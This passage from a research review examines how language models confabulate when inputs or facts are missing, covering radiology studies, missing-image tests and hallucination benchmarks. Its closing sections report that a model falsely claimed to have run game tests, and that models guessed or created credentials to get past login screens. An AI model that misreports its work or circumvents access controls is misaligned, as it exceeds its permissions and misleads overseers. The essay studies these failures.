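Three later studies tested models that write their own text. The RadTex researchers deleted every training sentence that referred to an earlier report and retrained the model. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) left the reports unchanged and trained a model to prefer responses without such references. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing information, training one copy of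 a model with earlier scans and other background where these were available. They trained another copy without this background, then tested both without it.

| Change to training | Reports with false references, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the references | 43.0% | About 0.1% |
| Prefer reports without them | 45% | 18% to 24% |
| Supply the background (detailed findings) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
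| Supply the background (summary) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

All three changes helped, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. The RadTex researchers used the same program to delete the references and to count them afterwards, so any wording the program missed would have remained after training without affecting the score. The preference figures come from an expert review of only 33 cases. Kang, Lee and colleagues counted words such as "stable" and "increased", which can also describe a single scan.

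Removing references can also remove useful information. For example, deleting "Improvement in pulmonary edema" loses the fact that the patient still has some fluid in the lungs. RadTex's clinical accuracy score fell by 4.0%. One version of preference training raised the share of reports with a serious error from 61% to 85%, while the other two raised it to 64% and 70%. Supplying the background did less harm. When both copies were tested without it, the copy trained with it scored between 1 point lower and 3 points higher on clinical accuracy than the copy trained without it, depending on the test.

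These results are strong evidence that a mismatch between a model's input and the text it is trained to write can cause confabulation. The RadTex experiment changed the training reports, and the false references almost disappeared. But a model trained on reports without comparisons stops making them without learning to check whether an earlier scan exists. The copy trained with background had some chance to learn this, since its training data included patients with and without earlier scans. It still made false references, perhaps because some training reports mentioned scans that the dataset didn't supply. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) tries to steer the model's internal activity away from these false references.

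None of these studies compares different ways that data can go missing. In the ordinary training data, the earlier scans are missing from every example, whatever they showed. A comparison would need one dataset with scans missing at random and another with scans missing because of what they showed.

### Gaps in the prompt

The reason information is missing from the prompt can also matter, because the gap itself is sometimes informative. If a hospital record has no result for a certain blood test, the doctor may have seen no need for it. A model that accounts for this can make a better prediction, regardless of what is missing from its training data.

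In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested ten language models on hospital records from 5,000 patients. Each model received a patient's laboratory results and estimated the chance that the patient would stay longer than a week, die in hospital, or return within 30 days. One version of the prompt left out missing tests. Others listed them as "not measured during observation window", included an instruction to consider why tests might be missing, or did both.

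The gaps were informative, as a simple statistical model made better predictions when its input included which tests were missing. Some language models could also explain what a gap might mean. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, attributed a missing lactate test to doctors not suspecting severe sepsis or shock.

But such reasoning didn't reliably improve the predictions. Marking the gaps and asking about them changed Qwen3 14B's predictions of death by more than 16% and GPT-OSS 20B's by more than 11%. GPT-OSS 20B became better calibrated on long stays but worse on deaths, and Qwen3 14B's calibration error rose by more than half. Placeholders had helped in AbsenceBench, where the models only had to find the gaps, not interpret them.

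Kobayashi and colleagues explain the mixed results by splitting the change in a model's error into two parts:

change in error = change in the lowest possible error + change in the model's shortfall

Marking the gaps can't raise the best possible error, because an ideal predictor can ignore information it doesn't need. The model's shortfall from that best grows if the model has wrong beliefs about what a gap means or handles the longer prompt badly. If marking the gaps lowers the best possible error from 0.40 to 0.35 but raises the shortfall from 0.05 to 0.12, the model's total error rises from 0.45 to 0.47, even though it has more information.

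Kobayashi and colleagues report that larger models tended to gain from the markers, while smaller ones sometimes did worse with them. This fits the expectation that a larger model handles the longer prompt better and keeps more of the benefit, but the effect of size was not statistically significant. With the instruction to consider missing tests, larger models tended to do worse at ranking patients by risk. The study tested only ten models from several families, so it could easily miss a real effect or suggest a false one.

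The second study did compare all three mechanisms. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the values from 29 tables and had five language models fill them in. Under MAR, a value's chance of removal depended on another column, and under MNAR, the highest values in each column were the most likely to be removed.

The table shows the typical error as a share of each column's range, averaged over the three removal rates. MICE is a standard statistical method that predicts each column from the others.

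| Method | Tables | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Real | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.322 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Real | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.358 |
| MICE | Real | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Synthetic | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Synthetic | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| MICE | Synthetic | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |

Every method did worst when data was missing not at random (MNAR). If high values are removed, the remaining values are lower on average, so a method that learns from them should guess too low. The measure ignores the direction of the error, so it can't confirm this. The removed values were also unusually high, which makes them harder to guess even for a method without this bias.

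The language models' advantage on the real tables probably came from their training data. Mangussi and colleagues chose those tables by asking Gemini to suggest 20, and they include some of the most widely used public datasets. On synthetic tables, which no model's training data could have covered, MICE did better under MCAR and MAR, and the methods performed about equally under MNAR. Training data can therefore make up for some of what a biased record leaves out, but only if it contains the relevant knowledge.

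The study by Mangussi and colleagues provides little evidence about confabulation, because the prompt told the models not to leave a value blank or mark it as unknown. The researchers measured hallucination by counting responses in an unusable format. By that measure, Claude and Gemini never hallucinated, although every value they filled in was a guess.

### An experiment that would test the mechanism

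None of these studies classifies the gaps in a training corpus by mechanism and uses that classification to predict a model's errors. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control how information went missing from the models' pretraining data. Researchers could control this by using invented facts.

They could start with 10,000 fictional buildings, of which 6,000 charge a pet deposit and 4,000 do not. Large landlords own half the buildings, and 20% of theirs charge nothing. Small landlords own the other half, and 60% of theirs charge nothing. The researchers would then write three training sets, each recording the terms for 5,000 buildings:

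| Mechanism | What the text records | Deposits | Absences | Share of absences: large / small landlords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 50% of all buildings | 3,000 | 2,000 | 20% / 60% |
| MAR | 80% of large landlords' buildings, 20% of small landlords' | 3,600 | 1,400 | 20% / 60% |
| MNAR | 80% of deposits, 5% of absences | 4,800 | 200 | 2% / 9% |

To keep rarity equal across the sets, half the records in each would appear once and half four times. The researchers would train several copies of the same model on each set, then ask them about unrecorded buildings, naming the type of landlord in each question.

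The last column gives the expected share of "no deposit" answers from each copy when it has to choose between "deposit" and "no deposit". The MCAR and MAR copies should be about right for both types of landlord. Across all 10,000 buildings, the MAR copy should make most of its mistakes about small landlords, because it has seen records for only a fifth of their buildings. The MNAR copy is likely to invent deposits for both types.

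The MNAR copy was also trained on far fewer absences, and that alone might explain its errors. A fourth training set could separate the two explanations. It would contain the same 4,800 deposits and 200 absences, but all the absences would come from one city where a form requires people to write "none". All 500 of that city's buildings would be recorded, and the text from everywhere else would mention only deposits. If only the number of absences matters, the third and fourth copies should invent deposits equally often. If the pattern of recording matters, the fourth copy should invent few deposits for new buildings in the city with the form and many elsewhere.

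The researchers should repeat the test with "I don't know" as an option, since a model might lean strongly toward an answer but rarely give it when it can decline. They should also attach complete leases that have no pet clause. If the model still invents deposits, its prior expectations have overridden the document, which is the failure that matters most to the tenant.

The same approach could work on real text. Because the training data for Olmo 3 are public, researchers could choose subjects for which an official register lists both presences and absences, and estimate how often the training text records each. They would publish their predictions before testing the model. The second hypothesis would gain support if these rates predicted invented answers better than the number of mentions did. The hardest step would be finding statements of absence among trillions of tokens, because people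 can say that something is missing in many ways.

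## How released models handle missing inputs and unknown facts

Outsiders can inspect Olmo 3's training data but not that of most commercial models, though they can still test how those models behave. Some tests check whether a model detects a missing input, and others check whether it reports that it lacks a fact. A model may do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Missing tools and attachments

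AI companies usually publish a "system card" with each major model, describing how they tested it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for input hallucinations, in which a model misrepresents what it was given. The test uses two sets of 500 prompts. In the first, the user asks for something that needs a tool the model doesn't have, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. In the second, the prompt refers to a missing attachment or contains an unfilled placeholder.

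Claude Opus 4.7 responded honestly to 89.5% of the prompts in one set and 91.8% in the other, compared with 84.8% and 93.8% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was ahead by about 24 prompts out of 500 in the first set and behind by 10 in the second, and the second gap could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 did worse with false premises, which it challenged 77.2% of the time.

Every prompt in both sets is missing something, so a model that always reported a missing file or tool would score 100%. To measure over-abstention, Anthropic would need to run the same prompts with the files attached and the tools switched on.

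The honesty tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) do not include these two sets. The card uses an automated audit to measure input hallucinations. An investigator model plays the user and sets up tasks in about 4,100 sessions with the model under test, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen scales. One scale covers inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages, which Mythos 5.1 did significantly less than previous Claude models.

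The audit score is harder to interpret than a failure rate. The judge applies nearly every scale to every session, including those where no file is involved, so Anthropic treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models. The scale also combines invented files with misreadings of files the model did receive, so Mythos 5.1 could have improved by reading more accurately, without getting better at noticing what is missing. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it has the best audit scores of any model so far, but an overall score doesn't show how a model handles a missing file.

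Anthropic also checks training sessions for cases where a model's final report contradicts what it did, for instance by claiming it ran a test when it didn't. On a shared set of training tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The check flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

One case closely resembles the missing-tool prompts. In a chat where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game, then reported that the second had won decisively in test runs that never took place. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into short English descriptions, and one description at that point in the response was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". This fits the account by Nguyen and colleagues, in which a model can carry a signal that it lacks grounds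 for an answer and still answer. However, this is only one case, and Anthropic drew it from a set of sessions, most of which its monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

### Images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when an image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, paintings and number plates, and sent them to models without any images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

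The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest available at the end of 2025. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence. Evaluators often use this instruction because it improves accuracy when an image is present. With it added, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is an image, even though it sounds cautious.

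These tests accessed the models through their APIs, the interfaces that other software uses. In the companies' own chat apps, the models detected missing images more often. When the researchers added a line such as "Number of attachments: 1", mirages returned at similar rates. A tenant who forgets to upload a photo in a chat app may therefore be less likely to get a made-up answer than one whose property manager's app loses the photo but still lists it as attached.

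Newer models may do better, but the evidence isn't clear. In the Carnegie Mellon study by Vohra, two of the three models rarely invented a diagnosis for a missing image, but the study let models leave the diagnosis blank on a form, which makes abstaining easier.

The Mirage study's scoring could slightly overstate the problem, because it would also count a response as a mirage if it gave only general advice, without describing an image or mentioning that the image was missing. The study's 200 questions, like Anthropic's two sets, are all absence cases, so they can't measure over-abstention.

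A developer can also catch the failure without retraining. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of a system that uses several models to interpret heart images. A coordinating program compares each model's answer with the one it gives when the image is withheld. If the two are much the same, the answer didn't depend on the image. The check reduced the system's mirage rate to zero and kept its diagnostic accuracy. Ordinary code could detect a file that never arrived by counting attachments before it calls the model.

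### Why a warning lowered the score

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from standard benchmarks, without telling the models. Their counts imply these results for GPT-5.1:

| Benchmark | Right with images | Right with images silently removed |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% |

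The questions are multiple choice with four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. GPT-5.1 did much better than that from the wording alone.

In a third condition, the prompt explained that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower than with silent removal in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

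Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in how the benchmark's questions are written when it treats the image as present, but reasons more conservatively from the question's content when told to guess. Familiarity with the benchmarks may also play a part, since naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. They tested only GPT-5.1 with the instruction to guess, however, and that prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from the wording.

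If the result holds, a test that counts only right answers can favour a model that fails to detect a missing image over one that detects it. The instructions also required an answer to every multiple-choice question, so a model could get no credit for reporting that the image was missing. The benchmark scores therefore measure how often a model guesses correctly without the image, and the 200 open questions test whether it reports that the image is missing.

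The researchers then trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 3B, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On new questions it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote convincing explanations that appeared to rest on the scans. Every training example paired a missing image with a definite answer, the opposite of an example that teaches a model to report absence. The model learned to write about evidence it never had, as with the radiology reports that mentioned earlier scans.

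### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

For unknown facts, the most widely reported current scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. The hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

This formula gives the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partly right or not at all. A second measure, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with L = 1.

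The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as these three hypothetical models show on 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5/5 = 100% | 90 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 64 | 16/80 = 20% | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0/100 = 0% | 0 |

Model A has the worst possible hallucination rate, even though it gives fewer than a third as many wrong answers as model B. Model C has the best possible rate but is useless.

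Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as measuring wrong answers on questions where the model should have declined or admitted ignorance, but sometimes answering was the right choice even though the answer was wrong. Suppose model A had a 95% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and couldn't tell which ones it would miss. Under the reject rule, it should answer all 100 unless the penalty for an error is at least 19 times the credit for a right answer. Abstaining on some would improve its hallucination rate but usually lower its net score.

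A very accurate model is especially prone to this effect, because the denominator contains so few questions that a handful of confident mistakes can make up most of them.

### Current scores

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. These are the leaders on each measure before Claude Fable 5.2 was added. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

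| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% | Command A+, 14% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 |

No model is in the top three on both accuracy and hallucination rate. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ. Fable has 68% right and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. That is 22 of the 32 questions in every hundred that it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%. For Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% fit only one split between right and wrong answers:

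| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Fable gives more correct answers, and it is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one. Above that, Carbon is better, and its lead grows quickly as the penalty rises. The comparison at L = 3 may be unfair to Fable, because the published scoring uses a penalty of 1 and a model could become more cautious if told the penalty was higher. Earlier models did so on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty in the question.

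Gemini 4 Argon's 4% also came with limited accuracy. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its score can't be above 46, and with so few wrong answers, it got at most about 48% right. It may have declined some questions it could have answered, but finding out how many would require making it guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

Training on the public test questions does not seem to have inflated these scores much. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. If developers had trained heavily on the public questions, the models should have scored noticeably higher on those.

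### More right answers and more wrong ones

Anthropic's recent models have tended to gain accuracy without becoming more willing to abstain. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and the overall index, but 15th for how rarely it hallucinated. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. Sonnet 5 is a partial exception, since Anthropic found that it hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

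Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Right and wrong answers must therefore have increased by about the same amount, so in effect Mythos 5.1 answered some additional questions and got about half of them right. That makes no difference at L = 1, but it is worse for anyone who minds an error more than they value a right answer.

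(The 57 isn't comparable with the 46 for Fable 5.1, although the underlying model is the same. Anthropic published its result a month before Artificial Analysis removed the easier questions.)

The same release invented or misreported files and messages (input hallucinations) less often than earlier Claude models, but it guessed at facts more often than Mythos 5. A single hallucination score would have hidden one or both of these changes. A general shift towards caution is unlikely to explain the improvement on inputs, because it should also have made the model abstain more often on factual questions.

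### What the companies disclose about training

None of these results shows why a model improved. In a chat app, a hidden instruction or a separate check for missing files could have the same effect without any change to the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes training on a mix of public, private and synthetic data, then further training towards the values in a published document. It does not give the number of training examples with missing information. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next card, found no meaningful change in the training summary.

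The Fable 5.1 card describes one fault in detail, which involves a missing input. Part of the model's reinforcement learning took place on simulated desktop computers. In a small fraction of these tasks, the model reached a login screen, but the prompt contained no username or password. The honest response would have been to report that the credentials were missing, but training favored attempts in which the model guessed common ones, such as "admin" and "admin123", or created new access keys to get around the login.

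Anthropic then built a test with login screens, using computers that had not had this fault in training. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess or find credentials every time. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the login screen.

This is unusually direct evidence about a commercial model, because it identifies training tasks that rewarded the wrong response when information was absent, and a matching habit elsewhere. It does not prove that the training caused the habit, since Anthropic did not compare the models with a copy trained without those tasks. A model that has learned to finish whatever it is asked to do might guess a password even without them.

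Anthropic responded by auditing all the simulated desktops in its training mix. About half of them either rewarded cheating or made it possible. The company withdrew those from future training until it could fix them, and added tasks designed to discourage such behaviour. Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent Claude models to exceed the limits it is given, but too much else could have changed between releases to attribute this to the repaired tasks.
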